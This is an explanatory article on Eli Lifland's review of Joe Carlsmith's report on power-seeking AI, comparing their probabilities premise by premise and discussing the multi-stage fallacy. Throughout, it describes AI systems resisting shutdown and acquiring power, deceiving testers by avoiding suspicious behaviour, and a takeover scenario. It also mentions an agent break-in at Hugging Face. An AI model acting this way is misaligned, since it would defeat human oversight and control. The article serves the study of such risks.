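# Eli Lifland's review of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

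## Carlsmith's six premises and how the report was reviewed

In September 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland published a review of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long report by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Lifland used Carlsmith's six premises to estimate a 30% chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith's initial estimate was 5%. Lifland guessed about 35–40% for AI-mediated existential catastrophe of any kind. He also complained that Carlsmith's way of breaking the risk into steps pushes readers toward low estimates.

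Carlsmith made a draft public in April 2021 and posted the report on the preprint server arXiv in June 2022. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, he defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or by a permanent loss of control over the future. He examines one route to it, in which people build AI systems, lose control over them, and end up permanently without power. He leaves aside deliberate misuse of AI, and puts less weight than some earlier writers on a sudden leap in AI abilities or on a single actor coming to dominate the world. He chose 2070 as the horizon because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

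### APS systems and why they might seek power

The argument concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Advanced capability means the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. Many smaller systems working together can count as one system. Agentic planning means the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means this model is accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the environment. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

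Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an agentic planner, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. A thermostat does not plan at all. A language model that writes a business plan on request is not an agentic planner either, unless it produces the plan to advance an objective of its own.

Carlsmith deliberately set the capability bar for APS systems lower than terms like "superintelligence" suggest. He was looking for conditions that a dangerous system would have to meet, and he accepts that some systems meeting them would not be very threatening. The low bar makes it more plausible that APS systems will exist by 2070, but also reduces the chance that any given one could overpower humanity.

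Carlsmith argues that these systems could seek power even if nobody builds in a desire for it. He defines power roughly as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. A system built to prove theorems and one built to sell furniture would both do better with more computing power and money, and worse if somebody switched them off. A planner whose model of the world is good enough to show this has a reason to gain power and resist losing it, whatever its final goal. Researchers call this hypothesis instrumental convergence. The definition includes planning and strategic awareness because, without them, the usefulness of power would not affect what a system does.

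Carlsmith calls unintended behaviour "misaligned" when it results from problems with a system's objectives. He and his reviewers call a system "PS-misaligned" if it is disposed to seek power in this unintended way. He contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or escape the cleaners, whereas a capable power-seeking system would work against the people trying to correct it. A system with no tendency to seek power could still do great harm, but only with the power it already had, and Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain that harm.

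Not every reviewer accepted this step. In the review form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel wrote that the discussion of instrumental convergence convinced him least. He suspected that it may be misleading to picture alignment as giving a system the right objectives. Carlsmith raises a related worry when he names muddiness about agency and objectives as one of the top candidates for how such arguments might go wrong.

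### The six premises and their product

These are the premises in plain words, with Carlsmith's original probability for each:

1. Timelines (65%). By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives (80%). There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%). It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
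4. High-impact failures (65%). Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars.
5. Disempowerment (40%). Some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%). This loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The premise about incentives covers cases where no one cares about strategic awareness as such, but companies could still have an incentive to build APS systems because they are the cheapest way to get some job done. Carlsmith compares this to a furniture trade in which flammable wood is the only or the cheapest material. Furniture makers then have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would gladly pay as much for a fire-resistant one. But he also notes that many tasks, such as translating languages or classifying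 proteins, do not seem to require agentic planning, and that highly specialised systems may have less need of it.

The third premise can be true even if aligned APS systems are possible to build, as long as dangerous ones that look fine are much easier to build. Garfinkel's summary of the argument in *Alignment report reviewer questions* explains that a dangerous system could look fine if it can predict which behaviour would make its designers suspicious. It can then avoid that behaviour, and testing will not tell it apart from a benign system. He adds that the more groups decide for themselves whether to use such systems, the more likely it is that at least one of them misjudges the risk or has extreme preferences.

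Garfinkel had the most trouble with the fifth premise. He understood that it covers futures in which AI systems kill everyone or a government of machines imprisons or persecutes people, but he was unsure what else it covers. He asked about the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which emulations of human minds take over. Carlsmith answered that he had in mind something close to Garfinkel's clear cases, plus futures in which nobody persecutes humans but they lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their ends. He described a takeover as "kind of an edge case" if it happened through voluntary trade but most people would not have wanted it on reflection. Two people who assign this premise different probabilities may therefore be picturing somewhat different outcomes.

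Every premise after the first comes with the condition that all the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is his probability for a world in which APS systems are feasible, the incentives are strong, alignment is hard, and deployed systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The conditions are what allow him to multiply. The probability that six things are all true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

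P(1 to 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1%. The running product falls to 52% after the second premise, 21% after the third, 13.5% after the fourth and 5.4% after the fifth. The two premises at 40% account for most of the proportional reduction.

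A reader can easily forget that the fourth question assumes the first three premises are true, and answer with the overall chance of high-impact failures instead. For a reader who otherwise agrees with Carlsmith, that chance is 13.5%, which already includes the doubts about feasibility, incentives and alignment difficulty. Using it in place of the 65% counts those doubts twice and lowers the final result from about 5% to about 1%.

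Carlsmith describes his estimate as "highly-unstable" and subjective, and writes that he mainly hopes to lay out the arguments in a way that makes debate productive. In May 2022, before Lifland published his review, Carlsmith reported in a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He did not give new probabilities for the premises there, so any step-by-step comparison with Lifland has to use Carlsmith's older numbers.

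### The questionnaire

Open Philanthropy solicited reviews of the draft and gave the reviewers a standard form. The form begins with general questions about whether the project's framing makes sense, what the key argument is, and whether the report is clear and convincing. It then covers the parts of the argument, starting with timelines and the definition of an APS system, and invites both objections and rough probabilities. According to the instructions, the claims are imprecise, but even rough numbers are preferable to words like "plausible" or "significant risk". Short answers were fine. By default the answers went to Carlsmith, who used them to improve the report, but reviewers could also send comments privately to a colleague of his.

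Carlsmith then wrote replies into the finished forms, marked with his initials. Garfinkel found the three-part definition of an APS system inelegant and suggested a single condition: that the system can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith liked the thought behind this but saw two problems. The condition would include systems that can produce plans without using them to pursue objectives of their own. It would also tie the definition to how much power a system can actually get, whereas he had deliberately measured capability against the world of 2021. Everyone may have stronger defences by the time APS systems arrive, so a system that would have been powerful in 2021 might not gain much power.

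Reviewers were at work by the summer of 2021, since Aschenbrenner (2021) dated his answers in *Alignment report reviewer questions* 10 August. Carlsmith (2021) published the first ten reviews on 16 December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with links to the full forms and a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. Two of the ten reviewers were anonymous, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format. The published reviews come from a small group of people whom Open Philanthropy chose and who agreed to appear, so their spread of opinion is weak evidence of what experts in general believed.

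### Lifland and his review

Lifland reviewed the report as a forecaster with some experience of machine learning. He had started Samotsvety with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere. The group makes joint predictions on public forecasting platforms and recruits mainly people with strong records of accuracy. In his last year as an undergraduate, he researched adversarial robustness, or how well models withstand inputs designed to fool them. He then worked at Ought, which applied AI to open-ended reasoning, and later founded Sage, a forecasting start-up.

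After leaving Sage, Lifland wanted to find out whether he was suited to thinking about AI risk full time. In *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape* (2023), an interview with Gooen, he recalled that he had planned to begin with a set of published debates between AI researchers, until Yagudin suggested Carlsmith's report. He and Yagudin read it section by section, wrote down their thoughts, and met three or four times a week for about an hour and a half. That took perhaps six weeks, and then they went through the existing reviews in the same way. Lifland valued the report because he thought that people had mostly been making up their numbers by intuition, and that the report gave them a structure to build on even if they disagreed with much of it.

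Lifland seems to have volunteered his review. He told Gooen that he "ended up writing" one after these sessions, and he mentioned no request from Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith states at the top of his list that Open Philanthropy solicited the reviews, but the list was nine months old when Lifland published his. Lifland's review resembles the solicited ones in form. In it, he answers a question about the overall probability of catastrophe from the six premises and includes replies from Carlsmith. The two had also talked about one of the points.

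Lifland had read all the earlier reviews before he published his own, which affects how far his numbers count as independent evidence. In *My take on What We Owe the Future* (Lifland 2022), he called the two most pessimistic reviews, by Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, the most compelling. That essay, which he posted on 1 September 2022 and also published on his blog Foxy Scout, criticises a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. He had also already worked through Carlsmith's six steps for the year 2100 in that essay, and arrived at about 35%.

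Lifland posted his review on 30 September 2022 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites that host much of the discussion of AI risk. The LessWrong copy of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives that date for both posts. The public post contains two excerpts from a longer Google document, one with the complaint about framing and one with the overall probability. Carlsmith added the review to his list on 14 October 2022.

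## Lifland's probabilities, premise by premise

Lifland gave the same probability as Carlsmith for two of the six premises and a higher one for the other four. The last column shows his probability divided by Carlsmith's original one.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 65% | 1.0 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 1.9 |
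| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 1.4 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 2.0 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 1.0 |
| All six | 5.1% | 30% | 5.8 |

The ratios multiply as the probabilities do, so four fairly modest differences produce a nearly sixfold gap. Most of it comes from disempowerment and alignment difficulty. If Carlsmith had used Lifland's numbers for those two premises and kept his own for the rest, his total would have risen from 5% to about 19%. If he had used Lifland's numbers only for incentives and high-impact failures, it would have risen to 8%.

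These ratios measure how much each disagreement affects the total, but they are a poorer guide to how strongly the two men disagree about a premise. Forecasters often measure that with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Carlsmith's odds on high-impact failures are a little under 2 to 1 and Lifland's are 9 to 1, a factor of almost five. That is slightly more than the factor for alignment difficulty (4.5), but it changes the total less because Carlsmith's 65% has little room to rise.

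Lifland and Carlsmith both put 65% on APS systems being feasible by 2070, so the gap between their risk estimates doesn't come from different expectations about how fast AI will advance. If such systems do become feasible by then, Lifland's estimate of the risk is about 46% and Carlsmith's is about 8%.

Lifland and Carlsmith also nearly agree on the chance of a costly failure that people survive with their power intact, which comes to about 8% for each. Lifland's first four premises give a 39% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage, against 13.5% for Carlsmith. But Lifland expects humanity to keep or regain control in one such case out of five, and Carlsmith in three out of five. Almost all of the extra risk in Lifland's estimate is therefore in failures that people cannot correct.

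By the time Lifland published, Carlsmith had raised his own overall probability to more than 10%, so their current estimates differed by less than a factor of three.

### The reasons Lifland gave

Lifland argued for very few of these numbers in public. In the excerpts he posted, he multiplies all six in one line and gives no reasons for any individual premise. In a one-line summary in his table of reviews, Carlsmith notes, without recording why, that Lifland puts a higher probability on incentives, alignment difficulty and "post-deployment catastrophe", which presumably covers both high-impact failures and disempowerment.

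Lifland comes closest to giving a reason when he says that many different actors may be able to build dangerous systems, and that readers of the premises tend to underweight this. Having many such actors could raise several of the conditional probabilities, but he does not say which ones or by how much.

Samotsvety quote a passage from Lifland's review of MacAskill's book in which he says he also updated somewhat after the group discussed Carlsmith's report. He had expected "tons of skepticism", but almost all of the forecasters seemed to give at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. Their estimates removed one reason for him to go lower, though they don't justify 30% without further argument.

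### Routes outside the six premises

Next to the 30%, Lifland wrote that he would predict "~35-40%" for any AI-mediated existential catastrophe, whether or not it follows the six steps. The relation between the two figures is:

P(any AI catastrophe) = P(premises 1 to 6 all true) + P(AI catastrophe with at least one premise false)

The first term on the right is his 30%, which leaves 5 to 10 percentage points for everything else. Lifland did not divide these up. Some presumably belong to deliberate misuse, which Carlsmith left out of his report. In the interview with Gooen, Lifland gave the example of somebody using a powerful system to create a bioweapon. The system does what its user wants, so there is no unintended power-seeking. He also mentioned "structural" catastrophes, which develop slowly from many actors' incentives and nobody can trace to a single mistake, although he found the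 category fuzzy.

The remainder would be cases where misaligned AI takes over even though one of the premises is strictly false. Lifland's example is the deployment of systems that are not even superficially attractive to deploy. Suppose testing reveals that the systems are dangerous, so no careful company would want them. The third premise, which requires them to look good enough to use, is then false, and multiplying the premises' probabilities leaves this case out of the total risk. But somebody could still release such a system accidentally or recklessly.

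Carlsmith knew about this gap. Soares had mentioned putting some additional probability on catastrophes that don't quite satisfy the premises, and Carlsmith asked which ones he meant. In Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith suggested that people might deploy unattractive systems unintentionally, that they might build APS systems without any strong incentive (for example, out of scientific curiosity), or that alignment might be easy and "we mess up anyway". Soares replied that he was mostly thinking of unintentional deployment, along with strange and surprising violations of one clause or another.

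On Lifland's figures, these routes make up at most a quarter of his total risk from AI, even if none of the extra 5 to 10 points came from misuse. Leaving them out makes 30% a low estimate of the overall danger, but it explains little of his disagreement with Carlsmith, because the two already differ on the six premises.

Lifland also wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness. The argument for instrumental convergence depends on it, but it is unclear how much a system has to understand about power. Carlsmith brought up AlphaStar, a program that can carry out clever plans in the video game StarCraft but whose skill would not generalise to strategic action elsewhere. He wondered whether a system could design working nanotechnology in a similarly narrow way, without responding to the general incentives to gain power.

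Drawing this line strictly makes APS systems less likely by 2070, while drawing it loosely includes more systems that would never seek power, which should lower the probabilities of the later premises. Lifland and Carlsmith both gave the timelines premise 65%, but they may have had somewhat different systems in mind.

### Other forecasts by Lifland and his group

Lifland and his fellow forecasters estimated the probabilities of several related events around the same time. These estimates have different dates and conditions, so they are not directly comparable.

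| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, review of MacAskill's book, September 2022 | AI takeover by 2100 | 35% |
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems arrive | 25% (range 3–91.5%) |
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% (range 4–98%) |
| Lifland, review of Carlsmith, September 2022 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 through the six premises | 30% |
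| Lifland, review of Carlsmith, September 2022 | Any AI-mediated existential catastrophe | about 35–40% |
| Lifland, interview with Gooen, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 | "maybe like 35% or 40%" |

Lifland gave 35% for 2100, only five points more than his 30% for 2070. In the review of MacAskill's book, he also put 80% on transformative AI by 2100, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Dividing 35% by 80% gives 44%, close to the 46% that his six numbers imply once APS systems are feasible. The comparison is rough because transformative AI and APS systems are not the same thing. Still, he seems to have held a fairly stable view of how dangerous advanced AI would be if it came, and to have treated the decades after 2070 mainly as extra time for it to arrive.

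The Samotsvety figures combine eleven forecasts. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest, converted the other nine to odds, took their geometric mean and converted the result back into a probability. He also calculated separate figures for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, the movement in which much of the concern about AI risk developed, before joining Samotsvety. They gave a combined 14% for takeover by 2100 and 23% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070. With only five people, the difference from the full group could be chance, but one would expect lower figures from them if the full group shared assumptions with the movement.

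The aggregate is also a poor independent check on Lifland. Most of the forecasters had read or skimmed Carlsmith's report, and the group had discussed it section by section. Lifland thanks ten people for forecasts, so the eleventh was probably his own. He was more pessimistic than the group on the question about 2100. He may have been more pessimistic on the other question too, since his 46% is above the group's 38% even though his figure counts only power-seeking. However, Samotsvety answered that question using the FTX Foundation's definition of AGI, which requires an economic transformation comparable to replacing human labour with cheap AI. That definition is more demanding than Carlsmith's definition of APS systems.

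In the same post, Lifland ranked the forecasts he would defer to. He gave first place to individuals with great judgment who had spent a great deal of time on AI risk, and second place to his own group's aggregate. He named Carlsmith as one of those individuals, even though he disagreed with him.

### Lifland's later statements

When Lifland told Gooen about the increase, he said that he didn't think much about the specific numbers and that the final figure is often of little value compared with the arguments. He has since worked largely on scenarios and forecasts of when particular AI abilities will arrive, at the AI Futures Project. He wrote *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a detailed story with one ending in which misaligned AI takes over and another in which humans keep control.

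In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview published in August, Lifland said he was "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well. He had tried a very simple model in which the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment, compared with what it would use going full speed on capabilities, and on how well its leaders make decisions. He doubted that such a model would be much use without a way to work out which goals a training process could produce and how far developers can select among them. This is a reason to treat his 75% for alignment difficulty as tentative, since he doesn't appear to have found a firmer basis for it in the four years since the review.

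He also put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take very few of its resources. This is compatible with his 95% on Carlsmith's last premise, since a permanent loss of control over the future counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives.

Other experts have given far lower probabilities for related risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert estimates of 0.3% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The 2050 estimate's horizon is twenty years shorter than Lifland's, but that probably doesn't explain so large a difference.

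### The premises in late 2026

The 65% for timelines now looks too low. In mid-August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI.

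Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research is evidence only about the automation of AI research. Progress in other fields may depend on data that AI companies can't collect quickly. This is a serious objection to the 2027 date for AI that beats experts at everything, but it barely weakens Carlsmith's first premise, which requires superiority at only some powerful tasks and allows another 44 years. Recent forecasting results also support higher probabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most.

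Setting the first premise to 100% and changing nothing else raises Lifland's total to 46% and Carlsmith's original total to 8%. But the other premises may depend on when the systems arrive. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070, and Lifland and colleagues write that companies are "not on track" to align a superhuman AI researcher. If early arrival leaves less time for safety work, the probabilities of the later premises should rise too.

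Commercial demand supports Carlsmith's second premise, which concerns incentives. Lifland told AXRP that the revenue growth Anthropic had reported for Claude Code, its programming tool, was very impressive. Such growth shows a strong incentive to build capable AI, but it is weaker evidence that the most profitable systems will be agentic planners with strategic awareness, as the premise requires.

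The most relevant event for high-impact failures is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was far below Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold.

The lack of a trillion-dollar failure so far is only mildly reassuring. In the scenario Lifland described on the AXRP podcast, the misaligned AI has no reason to escape or cause visible harm early on. It stays inside the company, where most of the computing power is, and becomes so useful that executives and then officials let it make their decisions. Humanity passes the point of no return around the end of 2027, more than two years before the AI attacks anyone.

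## The objection that the framing lowers estimates

Carlsmith asks how likely it is that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Lifland thought people should also ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which such a catastrophe has become very unlikely. In his view, people who think only about avoiding a bad outcome tend to put the risk too low. He called this objection a "serious complaint" and suspected that the problem affected Carlsmith and his reviewers as well as ordinary readers.

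### Win conditions

Lifland took the idea from strategy board games. Players often aim for a "win condition", a state in which they feel fairly confident of winning before the game is over. It might be a set of cards that puts them in a strong position to collect points.

For AI, his ultimate goal was a world in which aligned APS systems fill the universe with value and there is essentially no chance that anyone creates a dangerous misaligned one. He also described a possible intermediate state, crediting the example partly to a conversation with Carlsmith. In this state, the major AI developers agree to slow down, and aligned AI systems that fall short of the APS definition watch for dangerous AI systems. Those weaker systems, or whole brain emulations (detailed computer simulations of human brains), also do a great deal of alignment research. Alignment is still unsolved, but humanity has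 time and some protection while it works on the problem.

Suppose a company deploys an APS system in 2045 and it behaves well. That avoids one catastrophe, but a less careful company may deploy another system in 2046, and a third may follow in 2047. Humanity reaches a win condition only when something reliably stops all of them, or when alignment becomes so easy that even careless developers manage it.

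Lifland granted that Carlsmith's framing "should technically be fine". The fourth premise is about "some" deployed APS systems and the fifth adds up their power-seeking, so both already cover a failure by any developer. A perfect reasoner would reach the same probability of catastrophe under either framing. Lifland's objection is about human judgment, which he thinks goes wrong in two ways.

### Many actors and high probabilities

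Lifland thinks the premises lead people to picture a specific APS system, or a specific set of them, and to ask how likely it is to disempower humanity. This makes it very hard for them to account properly for how many actors could deploy such a system.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance of deploying a catastrophic system by 2070, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

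1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A reader who pictures one typical developer will estimate the risk at 5%. For the total risk to be 5%, each developer's risk would have to be about 0.26%.

The result depends heavily on the developers' failures being independent. If either all of them fail or none do, the total risk stays at 5%. Suppose instead that they all use the same alignment method, which has a 10% chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, each developer has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise none of them does. Each developer still has a 5% risk, but the total is only about 10%. The example also assumes that one bad deployment is enough to cause a catastrophe, although other developers' aligned systems might contain it.

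Carlsmith did consider the number of actors. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he argues that once some actors can build APS systems, more and more will be able to unless somebody prevents it, and that some of them will probably be overconfident or reckless. Developers who spend less on alignment may also advance faster, which could leave the least cautious people with the most powerful systems. But he notes that alignment may be easy for everyone, and that competition in industries such as pharmaceuticals hasn't always led to a race to the bottom on safety. He also cites the variety of actors to explain his 65% estimate for high-impact failures.

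The possibility that developers all succeed because alignment is easy is less reassuring at that point in the argument, because the fourth premise already assumes that alignment is hard. Protection then has to come largely from caution, regulation and coordination, and developers may differ a lot in how cautious they are. This somewhat supports Lifland's view that the conditional probabilities should be high.

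It is harder to tell whether readers underweight the number of actors. Garfinkel restated the point accurately in *Alignment report reviewer questions* and still put the probability of high-impact failures at only 50%. He may have weighed the point properly and found other considerations stronger, or understood it without adjusting his estimate enough. Lifland's claim is compatible with both explanations, so it is difficult to test on a single reader.

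His second mechanism, which makes the first problem worse, is that people avoid very high probabilities because giving them feels overconfident. With 60 independent developers instead of 20, the total in the example rises to 95%, and many people would hesitate to give that number even if their reasoning led to it.

Thinking about many actors can also produce estimates that are too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how this happens in disjunctive arguments, in which any one of several routes is enough. Someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes will greatly overestimate the total. If the 20 developers' true risk is 1% each rather than 5%, the total is 18% rather than 64%. Nobody has much basis for telling a 1% risk from a 5% risk in a situation that has never occurred.

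### Carlsmith's reply and the promised forecasts

Carlsmith answered that the probability of reaching a nearly optimal future is too broad a target. It depends on whether people will misuse aligned AI, whether the future will be mediocre even without an obvious catastrophe, and whether something unrelated to AI will destroy humanity, all of which were outside the scope of his report. But he agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which no actor deploys disempowering APS systems, and that he could perhaps have done more to highlight the need to reach such a state.

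Lifland accepted that his framing might make the project harder and that non-AI risks were out of scope. He replied that one can ask which states are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking which are close to optimal. For example, a dull and unjust world would be stable if it reliably prevented anyone from building misaligned APS systems. Carlsmith's objection works well against the ultimate goal Lifland had described, which combines safety with "filling the universe with value", but it has much less force against the narrower question about stability.

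The narrower question has its own problem, because Carlsmith's estimate ends in 2070 and the world could reach that year without either a catastrophe or a win condition having occurred. Lifland gave a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by then, and in many of those futures humanity will not have faced the danger yet. Subtracting the probability of a win condition from 100% would therefore overstate the risk by 2070, though Lifland did not propose doing this. He wanted people at least to make estimates under both framings and reconcile them, but to reconcile them they would also need a probability that the matter is still undecided in 2070.

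Lifland wrote that he or his forecasting group, Samotsvety, might publish some forecasts with more of a "win state" framing within a few months, which would probably clarify his suggestion. They don't appear to have done so. Three weeks before the review, Samotsvety had published forecasts of AI takeover and catastrophe, but the forecasters left out their reasons because they were short of time. Lifland said he might give those reasons in a later post.

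Lifland came closest to working out a win condition in 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which lists him as one of six authors. In this scenario, the US and China agree on a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and researchers use the extra time to solve alignment. It has a lot in common with the intermediate state he described in 2022. He and his co-authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction, and say only that it is plausible enough to aim for, which doesn't tell a forecaster how likely it is.

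After the exchange, Carlsmith also wrote about intermediate states in his March 2025 essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, whose milestones include a global pause, automated alignment researchers and enhanced human labour.

### The multi-stage fallacy

Lifland compared his complaint to an earlier one by Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares had accused Carlsmith of the "multi-stage fallacy", a term that comes from MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

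In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky discussed the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and given him about a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that a low initial estimate may have been reasonable, and that Silver's more likely error was to keep the later stages at 50% even assuming Trump had passed the earlier ones.

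Yudkowsky names three components of the fallacy:

1. People multiply absolute probabilities when they should use conditional ones. Even those who know the rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than actually seeing it happen.
2. They neglect alternative routes to the outcome, and so treat some steps as necessary when they aren't.
3. They prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more steps.

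Carlsmith had warned readers about much the same biases, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two to his 5% estimate to account for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

Not everyone agrees that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky's most extreme example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, mentions the claim that people make the opposite error of failing to multiply probabilities through a chain of independent events, which would make the final outcome seem too likely. Carlsmith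 similarly wrote in his report that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things it requires.

### Soares's argument and Carlsmith's reply

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argued that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with an estimate near 1 in 2^*n*. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had also written a three-step version of his argument, and Soares found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% fell comfortably between the two figures.

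| Probabilities used | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every step | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Carlsmith's | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Soares's | 77% | 69% |

Carlsmith's result hardly changes with the number of steps, but this is weak evidence against the fallacy. He had tried to keep his numbers consistent, and he was so used to thinking in six premises that he doubted the shorter version did much to remove the bias. Soares chose his six numbers quickly and correctly guessed beforehand that they would give a lower overall estimate than his three. The difference was 8 percentage points, while the gap between the two men was about 70, so most of their disagreement must have other causes. Carlsmith guessed that he placed more weight on comparatively optimistic possibilities for many variables.

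Carlsmith had also rewritten the premises in positive terms, beginning with a 35% chance that APS systems will not be feasible by 2070. He meant this to help readers who think it virtuous to be sceptical of any claim and so give low probabilities to all of them. Soares pointed out that this doesn't address his objection, because in the positive version humanity survives if any one of the six statements is true, so moderate probabilities, such as 50% each, now give a 63 in 64 chance of survival.

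He wanted to see survival broken into necessary steps as well. As an example, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that is competent about alignment. Somebody trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%:

0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5%

The same moderate uncertainty that made catastrophe look unlikely now makes survival look unlikely. Soares said these weren't his real numbers. He thinks the difficult task is to reconcile the conjunctive argument for catastrophe with the one for survival.

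Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that all three conditions are necessary. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity had a 20% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, the overall chance of survival in Soares's example would rise from 22.5% to 38%.

Soares, writing as So8res (2022), later gave a much longer list of requirements for survival in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. For example, at least one leading organisation needs a workable strategy and enough time to carry it out, and its managers need to be able to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones. He recognised that he could be committing the same fallacy in reverse. A society that can meet one requirement is more likely to meet the others, so the chance of survival must be higher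 than the product of the separate probabilities. He remained pessimistic because he thought the main common factor was humanity's general competence, which he rated very low.

Harms, another researcher at MIRI, gives a simple example of how large the reverse error can be. Someone who divides the next hundred years into single years, and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each, will arrive at a 63% chance of doom. They may have chosen 99% only because it sounded reasonable for a year they know nothing about.

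Carlsmith's main reply to Soares was that some arguments really are conjunctive. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. It is right to estimate this by multiplying the probabilities of its parts. Other arguments have fewer independent parts than they seem to, and it takes judgment to tell how conjunctive each one is. If a common cause links several steps, it should be its own premise. In Silver's case, that premise might have been that Trump was a really effective campaigner.

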